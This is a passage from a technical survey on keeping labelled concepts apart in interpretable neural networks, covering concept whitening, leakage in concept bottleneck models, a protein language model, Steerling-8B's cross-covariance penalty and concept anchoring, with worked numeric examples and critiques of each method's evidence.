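Testing the penalised SAE without adapting the language model would also help, because each penalty strength produced both a different dictionary and a different version of Gemma, and the gain for names could come from either. The source doesn't matter to someone who plans to use the whole procedure, but someone who wants to edit an existing model without retraining it might not get the same gain by adding the penalty to an SAE. The edits were also made after a single layer, so they don't show whether the penalty would work as well elsewhere in the model or at several layers at once.

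## Separating labelled concepts that often occur together

The Gemma experiments edited unlabelled features. With labelled concepts, researchers can check every activation against its label. But real concepts often occur together, so a model that detects them correctly will have correlated activations. Penalizing that correlation therefore pushes the model toward less accurate detection.

### What zero correlation costs

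In the earlier example of 100 photographs, 40 faces have a beard and a necktie, 40 have neither, 10 have only a beard and 10 have only a necktie. The outputs of a perfect beard detector and a perfect necktie detector have a correlation of 0.6. If each detector must still output yes for half the photographs, the correlation is zero only when each of the four combinations of outputs occurs 25 times. That requires at least 30 wrong outputs out of 200, so average accuracy falls from 100% to at most 85%.

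Graded activations can avoid these errors, but only by mixing the concepts. For example, the necktie activation could be 1 for a necktie alone, 0.4 for a necktie and a beard, 0 for neither and −0.6 for a beard alone. Its correlation with beards is exactly zero, and a threshold of 0.2 still detects every necktie. But each of the four values also indicates whether the face has a beard, so someone who sets the activation to 1 to add a necktie also specifies a face with no beard.

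An orthogonality penalty on the concept directions avoids this conflict, because it leaves the activations as correlated as the labels are.

### Concept whitening and the concept orthogonal loss

Whitening is a standard way to remove correlations from data. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, built it into image classifiers. Their module replaces batch normalisation, a common layer that centres and rescales each number in the hidden state separately. The first step is

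$$\psi(h) = W(h - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the average state and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Afterwards, every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. Rotating the space preserves both properties, so the second step looks for the rotation that best lines up the axes with the concepts:

$$\max_{q_1, \dots, q_k} \sum_j q_j \cdot \bar{\psi}_j \quad \text{with all } q_j \text{ perpendicular and of length 1}.$$

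Here $\bar{\psi}_j$ is the average whitened state over example images of concept $j$. The examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images don't need concept labels.

Chen and colleagues fixed a problem with directions estimated from ordinary networks by centring and whitening the states. Without these steps, if all the states lie far from the origin on one side, the directions towards any two concepts' examples are nearly parallel, however different the concepts are. After one extra pass through the training data, the modified networks were about as accurate as the originals. The axes also showed how a concept develops through the layers. In early layers, for example, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds.

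The method was designed for inspecting networks, and whitening can cause side effects when someone edits correlated concepts. In the beard example, where the original directions are already perpendicular, the two steps turn the beard activation into a multiple of "beard minus a third of necktie". A bearded man therefore scores lower on "beard" if he wears a necktie. Raising the new beard activation while holding the new necktie activation fixed raises the original necktie activation by a third as much as it raises the original beard activation. Raising the beard activation along its original axis would have left the original necktie activation unchanged.

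Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, proposed a concept orthogonal loss for bottleneck models. Despite its name, it doesn't compare concept directions. It compares the hidden states of pairs of images in the layer before the concept predictions:

$$\text{loss} = (1 - s_{\text{same}}) + \lambda \, |s_{\text{different}}|.$$

For each concept, $s_{\text{same}}$ sums the cosines between images with the same label, and $s_{\text{different}}$ sums those between images with different labels. The loss pulls same-label pairs together and pushes different-label pairs towards right angles.

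This loss does little to separate a beard from a necktie. If one photograph shows both and another shows only a beard, the pair counts as "same" for beards and "different" for neckties. When $\lambda = 1$ and $s_{\text{different}}$ is positive, the two contributions cancel. The loss then acts only on pairs that match on both concepts or differ on both, and these pairs provide no information about how to tell the concepts apart.

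The loss improved concept accuracy on the bird photographs, from 93.2% to 96.4% in a jointly trained bottleneck model and from 93.9% to 97.3% in the researchers' own design. But a detector that partly relies on neckties to find beards will also do well on photographs where the two occur together, so higher accuracy isn't evidence of separation. The researchers also rounded every activation at test time to check whether the final stage relied on more than yes-or-no concept predictions. Species accuracy fell from 83.6% to 83.0% without the loss and from 84.1% to 84.0% with it, but both drops are within the reported variation between runs.

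### Orthogonalising concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction that someone estimates in a trained network from examples with and without a concept. Erogullari and colleagues estimate the vectors for all concepts together and add an orthogonality penalty:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{direction}} + \alpha \, \|CC^\top - I\|_F^2.$$

The first term measures how well the vectors account for the difference between states with and without each concept. The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, so the entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines between them, and the penalty is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. A variant gives extra weight to chosen pairs. The method doesn't change the network, so trying it takes little compute.

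They tested the penalty on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Without the penalty, the vectors for some pairs of attributes, such as "beard" and "necktie" or "smiling" and "high cheekbones", pointed in similar directions. The vectors for "mustache" and "makeup", which rarely occur together, pointed in opposite directions. In two image classifiers, the penalty made the vectors for all 40 labelled attributes almost perpendicular to each other.

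To check that the vectors still represented their concepts, the researchers measured how well each one detected its concept. They used AUROC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. With penalty weights from $10^{-4}$ to 1, one classifier's vectors became perpendicular while average AUROC stayed the same or rose slightly. At much larger weights, average AUROC fell sharply because the penalty outweighed the term that ties each vector to its concept. The effect also varied by concept, with detection improving most for "pale skin" and worsening most for "young".

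AUROC is a weak check on whether a vector is right for editing, because a vector can score well for one concept while pointing mostly at another. In the beard example, the estimated "necktie" direction was (0.6, 1), where the first coordinate stands for beards and the second for neckties. This direction points mostly at neckties, but it detects beards with an AUROC of 0.96 because most bearded men in the photographs wear neckties.

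The orthogonality penalty pushes concept vectors towards right angles regardless of the angle between the true directions, so whether it improves the vectors depends on how the network stores the concepts. Suppose the network stores "beard" and "necktie" at right angles, and the estimated vectors, in coordinates along those directions, are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The estimates are too close together, and rotating both outwards equally until they are perpendicular recovers the true directions. If the true directions instead have a cosine of 0.6, rotating the estimates to right angles goes too far, and adding one unit along the resulting "beard" vector adds 1.19 units of beard and removes 0.40 units of necktie.

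Balanced comparisons handle both cases without a penalty. Among men who all wear neckties, subtracting the average state for clean-shaven men from the average for bearded men gives the true "beard" direction, whatever its angle to "necktie". This requires enough examples of the rare combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of concepts. Fitting all the concepts together in one regression needs fewer examples if their contributions to the state add up. Erogullari and colleagues compared their method only with vectors estimated one at a time, so their results don't show whether the penalty works better than balanced comparisons or joint regression.

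### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Erogullari and colleagues tested the vectors on two kinds of edit. In the first, they added the "necktie" vector at several strengths to the internal state of an image generator trained on CelebA. The ordinary vector added moustaches and eyeglasses along with the necktie, while the orthogonalised one mostly added only the necktie. The evidence consists of example faces. The researchers didn't measure how often the side effects occurred or compare the two vectors at strengths that changed the necktie equally.

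The second test measured the damage from removing a concept. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without one. To repair the classifier, they removed the part of each hidden state along the "timestamp" vector.

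With the ordinary vector, accuracy improved only slightly on test photographs that all had timestamps and dropped considerably on photographs without them. With the orthogonalised vector, the classifier did well on both. This is the better evidence of the two because it measures harm to something other than the target. The ordinary "timestamp" vector probably overlapped a lot with the "blond hair" vector, because timestamps were 80 times as common on photographs of blond people, so removing it would also erase information the classifier needed. The penalty could protect that information because it covered all 42 concepts, including blond hair.

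However, the test used one classifier and an artificial mark with no natural relation to hair. It is reasonable to assume that the directions for the mark and hair are at right angles, but this may not be a reasonable assumption for "smiling" and "high cheekbones".

### Leakage

Making concept directions perpendicular doesn't limit how much information an activation carries. In a bottleneck model, a concept activation can carry information beyond its own concept, which is called leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish leakage about the model's final answer from leakage about other concepts.

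Information is "extra" if it exceeds what the true labels carry about each other. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the 100 photographs, the odds that a face has a necktie are 50–50, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning that the face has a beard changes the odds to 80–20, which leaves 0.72 bits, so a perfect beard label carries 0.28 bits about neckties. A beard activation leaks if it carries more than that. Two perfect yes-or-no detectors therefore leak nothing, even though their correlation is 0.6. The graded necktie activation that had zero correlation with beards leaks as much as possible, because it carries the full 1 bit about beards.

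Parisini and colleagues demonstrate leakage with a task in which the right answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When they trained the whole model together and gave the concept labels little weight, the first concept's activation came to resemble the final answer more than its own concept. For instance, it could be 0.1 when neither concept is present and 0.4 when only the second is. Both values count as "absent", so concept accuracy is perfect, but the final stage can detect the second concept from the first concept's activation. If a user corrects the second concept to "absent", the first concept's activation is still 0.4, so the answer may stay "yes".

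The researchers trace leakage to several causes, including weak concept supervision, a final stage too simple for the task, and a set of concepts with too little information to determine the answer. For example, a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy may need information about whether the cancer has spread, which none of its concepts covers. Training then rewards the model for encoding that information in a concept such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

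*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that extra information about the answer can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) discusses one way to keep the useful information, which is to confine it to a component perpendicular to the one that users edit.

Making the concepts themselves perpendicular doesn't stop leakage. Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which raises accuracy. For each image, the model produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and blends them according to how likely the concept is:

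$$v_i = p_i \, v_i^{+} + (1 - p_i) \, v_i^{-}.$$

The final stage takes these blends as input. Suppose "beard" uses the first two coordinates and "necktie" the last two, so that their vectors are perpendicular on every image. The "beard present" vector can still be (1, 1, 0, 0) when the person wears a necktie and (1, −1, 0, 0) when they don't. If a user corrects "necktie" by changing its $p_i$, the necktie information in the beard vector stays the same. Parisini and colleagues found both kinds of leakage in these models.

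### Limiting what an activation can carry

Almost any bottleneck model can leak, because the usual training loss asks each activation to predict its concept and never asks it to leave anything else out. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that an activation could in principle encode the entire input and still satisfy this loss. They add a term that makes each activation predictable from its own label:

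$$\gamma \sum_j \tfrac{1}{2}(z_j - t_j)^2, \qquad t_j = 3 \text{ if concept } j \text{ is present}, \; -3 \text{ if absent}.$$

The term penalises any difference in activation between images that share a label. During training, the model also adds random noise to the activations, which masks small differences that could carry other information. Unlike decorrelation, this doesn't conflict with accuracy on the concepts. If every activation reaches its target, the beard and necktie activations still have a correlation of 0.6.

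The targets also give users specific values to set when they edit a concept. Ordinary bottleneck models often convert an activation to a probability with a function that reaches 0 and 1 only at infinity, so no finite activation corresponds to a concept being certainly present or absent. In practice, people use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training activations instead.

To measure leakage, the researchers withheld labels for some properties of the images. They then tested how much of the uncertainty about those properties the activations removed, beyond what the labelled concepts already revealed:

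| Images | Extra information: no limit | Weak limit | Strong limit | Task accuracy: no limit | Weak limit | Strong limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

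The first row is the clearest evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts that contain little information about shape, yet the ordinary bottleneck model was 99.9% accurate. With a strong limit, accuracy fell to 24.9%, so most of the original accuracy must have come from leaked information. The limit removed much less on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 even the strong version removed only about a twentieth of the extra information.

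The researchers also corrected concepts one at a time and tracked the error in the final answer. In ordinary bottleneck models, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suggests that these models were using leaked information, which the correction destroyed. Models with a weak or medium limit generally gained the most from corrections on CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs. On the animal photographs, where there was little leakage to begin with, all the designs did about equally well.

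Limiting a detector's activation doesn't determine which parts of an image it uses. If a shadow hides the chin in a photograph, a necktie is good evidence of a beard, and an accurate detector will use it. The activation may then match the beard labels closely while also responding to neckties.

### Correction curves on bird photographs

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, limit the total information that the concepts carry about the input. Training aims to maximise

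$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta \, I(X;C),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $X$ is the input, $Z$ is an earlier hidden state, $C$ is the set of concept activations and $Y$ is the answer. The last term penalises legitimate information about the concepts along with leakage, and the first two terms have to protect what is useful.

On the bird photographs, the penalty raised the species accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck model from 70.8% to 72.7%. One leakage score, which measures how much information each activation contains about other concepts beyond what the labels contain, fell from 4.69 to 2.01. The score also fell in the five other types of bottleneck model tested, though only slightly in one whose two stages were trained separately on yes-or-no concepts.

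The researchers then replaced randomly chosen groups of predicted concepts with the true values, averaging over five random orders. Accuracy rose steadily with each corrected group in the penalised models, but dipped partway through in the jointly trained model without the penalty. Accuracy averaged over the whole curve was 54.4% without the penalty and 65.6% with it. Both averages are hard to reconcile with the higher accuracies reported before any correction, since a curve that rises steadily from 72.7% can't average 65.6%. The figures may come from different runs, and the comparison between the two models is more informative than either number alone.

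It is also unclear whether limiting information caused the improvement. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that the concepts in some ordinary bottleneck models carried less information about the input than those in the penalised models. They suggest that ordinary training discards useful information indiscriminately, while their method discards it selectively. But the penalised models also had an extra layer that adds noise to the activations, which could help by itself. Changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.75 made almost no difference to accuracy. Testing a version with the noise layer and $\beta = 0$ for both leakage and accuracy would help to separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty.

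### Organising the units behind each concept

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) examined the units that feed the concept predictions. They sorted a layer's units into 16 groups by the similarity of their activations and calculated two scores. Coherence is high if the units in a group all respond to the same concept. Coverage is high if most of the units relevant to a concept are in one group. Their integrity score is the geometric mean of the two.

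They also trained a model with a term that rewards similar activations within a group and penalises them between groups. On the bird photographs, this raised integrity from 0.50 to 0.62, while concept accuracy stayed at about 91%. To test whether the concepts relied on irrelevant surroundings, they masked the backgrounds. Task accuracy then fell less with the new term than without it, by 41.5% compared with 44.9% on birds, 28.6% compared with 40.0% on animals, and 30.4% compared with 41.3% on faces.

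The advantage did not clearly extend to edits. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the new model improved more than a concept embedding model but no more than an ordinary bottleneck model. They trained each model once, did not measure leakage directly, and describe the link between integrity and behaviour as an association. The term may bring back the original conflict for concepts that occur together, because it pushes the activations of the "beard" and "necktie" units apart if the units are in different groups and pulls them together if they share one.

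### Updating related concepts after a correction

Correlations between concepts can also be useful. If a model predicts a 50% chance that a blurry face has a beard, and a user confirms that there is a necktie, the chance of a beard should rise to 80%. An ordinary bottleneck model changes only its necktie prediction.

*Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to make these updates. After each correction, the network takes all the concept activations and predicts new values for the concepts the user hasn't corrected, while the user's own values stay fixed. The user then checks the concept whose updated value is most uncertain. Training needs only the usual concept labels, and the original model can stay unchanged.

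On the bird photographs, users needed to make about 16 corrections instead of 24 for the model to reach 93.9% accuracy, its maximum with every concept corrected. On the animal photographs, they needed 12 instead of 19 for it to reach 98%. The gain was small on CelebA, where the model used only eight concepts and accuracy stayed below 38% even with all of them corrected.

A model can use correlations in this way without causing leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that explicitly represents the dependencies between concepts. One of its tests shuffles the concepts and retrains the model. If the model still classified images better than chance, it would have to be using information beyond the concepts' meanings. This test and a second one found no sign of leakage.

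Realignment would nevertheless score badly in an edit-effect table. Correcting "necktie" raises "beard" from 50% to 80%, a change of about 1.4 in log-odds, which the table would count as a side effect. Someone who corrects a prediction is reporting a fact about the photograph, and that fact is evidence about everything that tends to occur with it. An edit meant to isolate a cause instead tests what would change if only the necktie were different. That edit should leave the beard activation where it was, because putting a necktie on a man doesn't give him a beard.

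The same model can support both uses if the update is optional. When a radiologist sees a bone spur that the X-ray model missed, it makes sense to also update the findings that usually accompany bone spurs. To find out how much the bone spur itself contributes to the severity grade, the radiologist should switch the update off and hold the other nine findings fixed.

Updates based on correlations can also introduce errors in related concepts that isolated edits would not. A mistaken correction spreads to those concepts, and even a correct one can make them wrong if the usual pattern no longer holds. In photographs of schoolboys in uniform, a necktie doesn't make a beard more likely, but a network trained on the 100 photographs would still raise its estimate of the chance of a beard to 80%.

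## Keeping labelled concepts apart from everything else a model encodes

Some classifiers can work from labelled concepts alone, but a model that generates text or images also needs an unlabelled part, because no list of concepts covers everything in a sentence or picture. This unlabelled part can undermine edits. Suppose a language model has a labelled concept for legal topics, and its unlabelled part also encodes that the text is about law. Setting the labelled concept to zero may then change very little, because the output layer still gets the same information from the unlabelled part.

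### Two channels in a protein model

Ismail and other researchers developed concept bottleneck generative models for images. These models have one channel for labelled concepts and another for everything else, and an orthogonality penalty pushes the two channels' vectors towards right angles. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapts this design to proteins in a model called CB-pLM. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by filling in masked amino acids, much as a language model can learn by filling in missing words.

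CB-pLM predicts 718 concept activations for the whole protein. Each activation scales a short learned vector, and these vectors joined end to end form the known part $z$. A separate network produces an unknown part $u_t$ for each position $t$ in the chain. A single linear layer then takes both parts and scores the possible amino acids. For a protein with $s$ positions, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{s} \sum_{t=1}^{s} |\cos(z, u_t)|.$$

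The penalty can be zero even if the unknown part contains a full copy of a concept. Let $c$ be a concept's activation, and suppose the known part is $(c, 0)$ and the unknown part is $(0, c)$. Their cosine is zero for every protein, but the linear layer has separate weights for the two parts and can use $c$ from either. If it relies on the copy, editing the labelled activation has no effect on the layer's output. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty encourages separation but does not guarantee it.

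Most of the 718 concepts are database annotations, such as a protein's species or function. The researchers tested edits on the 14 that software can calculate from the sequence, including molecular weight, electric charge and the share of aromatic amino acids. To test raising a property, they took the 10,000 proteins with the lowest values, masked 5% of each sequence, set the concept to its maximum and used the model to fill in the masked parts. They tested lowering it in the same way on the 10,000 proteins with the highest values.

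CB-pLM moved the property in the intended direction almost every time, beating the comparison models by more than 15%, and its average change was about three times as large as theirs. Editing charge and water-repellence one after the other moved both as intended in 94% of cases. The choice of proteins somewhat inflates every model's results, since replacing part of an extreme protein with typical amino acids tends to make it less extreme even without an edit.

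These gains can't be attributed to the penalty, because the two comparison models differ from CB-pLM in several ways at once. Both receive the concept values as extra inputs, and neither has a bottleneck, a linear final layer or an orthogonality penalty. One also masks positions at random, while CB-pLM masks the positions that most limit the property. In a separate test on CB-pLM, random masking halved the average effect, from 0.044 to 0.022. The other model chooses positions as CB-pLM does, so it is the fairer baseline, but it still has the other differences. Isolating the penalty's effect would require comparing CB-pLM with a version whose penalty weight is zero.

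The linear layer's weights can show, before any edit, that editing a concept is unlikely to work. Ismail and colleagues trained a faulty version that scaled aromaticity badly. Its final weights for that concept were all close to zero, and editing aromaticity had no effect. A large weight is less informative, because the unknown part may still hold a copy of the concept.

They also recorded how each edit changed the other 13 properties. The side effects resembled the correlations between properties in real proteins. For example, the amino acids tryptophan and tyrosine count towards both aromaticity and the absorption of ultraviolet light, so adding them raises both. An edit could avoid this by adding phenylalanine, which counts towards aromaticity but not absorption. The training doesn't encourage such edits, since the penalty has no term that compares one labelled concept with another.

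### Three parts of a hidden state

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary text with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. The model generates text by filling in masked tokens, one block of 64 at a time. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and the model learns about three times as many unlabelled ones itself.

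Just before the output layer, the model splits each hidden state into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Here $k_i$ and $K_i$ are the activation and direction of a labelled concept, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ are those of an unlabelled one. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the first two parts do not capture.

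The residual ensures that the three parts always add up to the original state, even if the concepts are meaningless. It has to stay fixed during an edit, because recalculating it after $k_i$ changes would cancel the edit exactly.

Training randomly drops the residual 10% of the time in the main stage and 30% of the time in a later stage called mid-training, to discourage the model from relying on it. Mid-training also makes the concepts sparse by allowing at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled ones to be active on each token, which leaves at most 160 to inspect per token.

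### The cross-covariance penalty

To stop the unknown part from duplicating the known part, Madsen and colleagues penalise covariance between them:

$$L_{\text{indep}} = \frac{1}{d^2 (N-1)} \left\| \Psi^\top \Phi \right\|_F^2.$$

The rows of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are the known and unknown parts of the state for $N$ masked tokens, after subtracting their averages, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The penalty compares each coordinate of the known part with each coordinate of the unknown part. Suppose a coordinate of the known part is 1, 1, 0, 0 on four tokens. If a coordinate of the unknown part is also 1, 1, 0, 0, the products of their deviations from average add up to 1, and the penalty is positive. If the unknown coordinate is 1, 0, 1, 0 instead, the products add up to 0.

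This penalty would detect the copy that the cosine penalty missed, because it compares coordinates in different positions. But it detects only linear relations. For example, two labelled concepts could occur independently, each half the time, while an unlabelled concept is active when exactly one of them is present and inactive otherwise. The unlabelled concept would have zero covariance with each labelled concept, even though the two together determine it.

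The penalty trains only the network that produces the unknown part, so it does nothing to separate labelled concepts from each other. "Contract law" and "court procedure" could have identical directions without being penalised. Madsen and colleagues argue that their design avoids superposition because each concept has its own learned vector, but 33,000 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a state with a few thousand dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that an edit of strength 1 has, on average, a total squared spillover of at least 7 onto the other labelled concepts, when each is read along its own direction.

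In mid-training, the researchers added a second term that applies the same penalty between the residual and the known part. If both terms reached zero, nothing outside the known part would be linearly related to it, so everything that tends to accompany a labelled concept would have to be in the known part. For example, legal texts often have long sentences, so the "legal" direction would have to include sentence length, and raising "legal" would make sentences longer. The penalty applies equally to redundant copies of a concept and to things that merely tend to occur with it.

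### What one edit does to the next word

The output layer is linear, so a word's score is the sum of the contributions from the three parts. Suppose "legal" has an activation of 0.5, and the model is choosing between "court" and "garden". The dot product of the "legal" direction with the output vector is 2 for "court" and −1 for "garden":

| Contribution | "court" | "garden" |
|---|---|---|
| "Legal" (activation 0.5) | 1.0 | −0.5 |
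| Unknown part | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total score | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With equal scores, each word has a probability of 50%. Raising "legal" from 0.5 to 1 adds another 1.0 to the score for "court" and takes another 0.5 from the score for "garden". The scores become 3.0 and 1.5, so "court" now has a probability of 82%. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the effect of such an edit in advance for every word in the vocabulary, and the effects of two edits on the scores add exactly.

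The edit can fail to remove the legal topic if the unknown part also encodes it. If that part contributed 3.5 to "court" instead of 0.5, the scores would start at 5.0 and 2.0, and "court" would have a probability of 95%. Setting "legal" to zero would change the scores to 4.0 and 2.5, an exactly predictable effect, but "court" would still have a probability of 82%.

The calculation holds for only one step. Once the model has written "court", it uses that word to compute later hidden states, so all three parts can change. An edit can also change the order in which the model fills positions, because it starts with the one where it is most confident. Predicting the rest of the text would require running the model.

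### Steering Steerling-8B

Unlike the simple edit in the example, the paper's main steering method adds a labelled concept's direction to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The later layers process the change before it reaches the output layer, so even its effect on the next word is no longer a simple sum. The researchers scale each edit so that its largest direct effect on any word's score is the same for all concepts, but this doesn't equalise the effects after the intervening layers.

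To suppress a concept, they subtract its direction and lower the scores of words aligned with it, leaving other words' scores unchanged. In the example, removing the whole contribution of "legal" would lower "court" to 1.0 and raise "garden" to 2.5, giving "garden" a probability of 82%. Lowering only the scores of aligned words keeps "garden" at 2.0, but its probability still rises to 73% because probabilities must add up to 100%.

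In the evaluation, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens while the researchers steered it towards each of 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model judged how clearly the concept appeared and how good the text was, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

| Condition | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
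| Before mid-training, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text. Before mid-training, roughly a third of concepts did not activate at any edit strength. Madsen and colleagues associate this failure with less frequent concepts and attribute it to the model never having encountered such edits during training. They therefore added short phases to mid-training in which they injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating it and for using words associated with it.

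They tested these phases by comparing two shorter runs, with and without them. With the phases, the concept score rose from 1.208 to 1.244 and quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. The concept score before mid-training was 1.072, so most of its improvement came from something other than these phases. After the full mid-training run, steering still scored slightly below prompting the model before mid-training, and prompting the mid-trained model might score even higher.

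These scores don't measure whether an edit is selective, because the judge checked only for the target concept. The steering phases also didn't reward leaving other concepts unchanged.

### Does separation improve with scale?

The paper also measures separation by calculating the cross-covariance penalty on text held out from training. The penalty fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during mid-training, then rose to 2.86 after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, so the version meant for answering users has the most overlap between its known and unknown parts. The penalty had also spiked late in the main training stage, when the researchers were masking most of the input and the model was relying more on its own concept predictions than on the labels.

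These values are hard to interpret because covariance depends on the size of the vectors as well as on how closely they are related. Halving the length of the unknown part's vectors would cut the measure to a quarter without removing any information. With this formula, evaluating more tokens at once also raises the value.

A second measure, concept contribution, is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts instead of the residual, ignoring signs. It was 0.88 after mid-training. The measure counts both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so the share from labelled concepts alone may be lower. For "court" in the example, concept contribution is (1.0 + 0.5) / 2.0 = 0.75, but the labelled concept "legal" accounts for only half the score.

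To study scaling, the researchers trained smaller models across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. Both measures improved with compute, both in models that fill in masked text and in conventional models that write from left to right. The trend in separation depended heavily on the last stage of training, when the models began to rely on their own predictions and sparse concepts. The penalty was between 30 and 80 before that stage, with almost no trend, and between 5 and 20 afterwards, when larger models clearly did better.

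The paper concludes that Steerling-8B separated its known and unknown parts better than expected from the small models, but this conclusion depends on which forecast is used. A forecast based on compute alone gave 2.16, so the actual value of 1.55 was better than expected (lower is better). A forecast based on model size and training tokens gave 0.62, which makes 1.55 much worse than expected. The second forecast fitted the small models better, explaining 94% of the variation compared with 75% for the first.

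### What the ablations leave out

Madsen and colleagues chose their training recipe using small experiments on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They varied the block size, the masking schedule, the number of unlabelled concepts, how those concepts' directions were compressed, how often true labels replaced predicted ones, and whether the residual was used. None of these experiments removed the independence penalty. Their standard measures also didn't include separation or steering, so we can't tell from them how the other choices affected these properties.

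In December 2025, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, so every prediction had to go through labelled or unlabelled concepts. The later experiment helps to explain why the newer version has a residual. Removing it raised concept contribution to 1 by definition but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests the choice of sensible continuations, from about 36% to 31%. The researchers kept the residual, which leaves a third place where a copy of a concept could remain.

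The December post also didn't divide its penalty by $d^2$, so the penalty values aren't comparable with the later ones. The post gave examples of removing unwanted concepts but no scores. The 2026 paper improved on this with scored tests, which revealed the steering problems that led to the changes in mid-training.

A comparison with and without the penalty should include lowering a labelled concept, because a copy of that concept in the unknown part matters most when someone tries to remove the concept.

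### Reserving a direction with a few labels

Another approach fixes a concept's location at the start of training and keeps other content away from it. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tried this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using small autoencoders trained on colours. Each autoencoder compresses a colour's red, green and blue values into a unit-length vector of four or five numbers, then reconstructs the colour from that vector.

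Training anchors red to a direction $v$, the first coordinate. Each training example labelled "red" adds a loss of $1 - \hat{z} \cdot v$, where $\hat{z}$ is the example's vector. This pulls red towards $v$. A separate term spreads the colours out by penalising the cosine between each pair of examples, raised to the power of 100. A cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 and one of 0.9 contributes 0.00003, so the term affects only near-duplicates.

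On average, 83 of about 96,000 training examples had a red label, or less than 0.1%. The labels were less sparse than this sounds, because the examples were drawn repeatedly from 512 colours. Pure red came up about 188 times and was labelled 8% of the time, or about 15 times. A language model would rarely see the same labelled passage that often.

Some models also had a penalty that pushed every colour away from the first coordinate and another that pushed colours away from the direction opposite red. The researchers made this repulsion strong early in training to clear the space, then weakened it so the anchor could pull red in.

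They tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the part of a colour's vector that points towards red, and it can be switched off again. Weight removal permanently deletes the connections to and from the first coordinate. The table shows how much each method increased the squared reconstruction error:

| Colour | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: weight removal | With repulsion: suppression | With repulsion: weight removal |
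|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor alone, removing red's coordinate also destroyed cyan, the opposite colour. The anchor had placed red at the positive end of the coordinate but did not keep cyan off the negative end. Suppression left cyan intact because it acts only on colours that point towards red. With repulsion, weight removal damaged red and left all the other listed colours intact.

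This is unusually direct evidence that keeping other content out of a concept's direction can prevent a side effect. But the model with repulsion also had a deeper network and five coordinates instead of four. A colour varies in three ways, and so does a vector of length 1 with four coordinates, so the smaller model had no spare dimension. A five-coordinate model without repulsion would show whether the extra coordinate alone is enough to prevent the side effect.

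### Predicting the damage to similar colours

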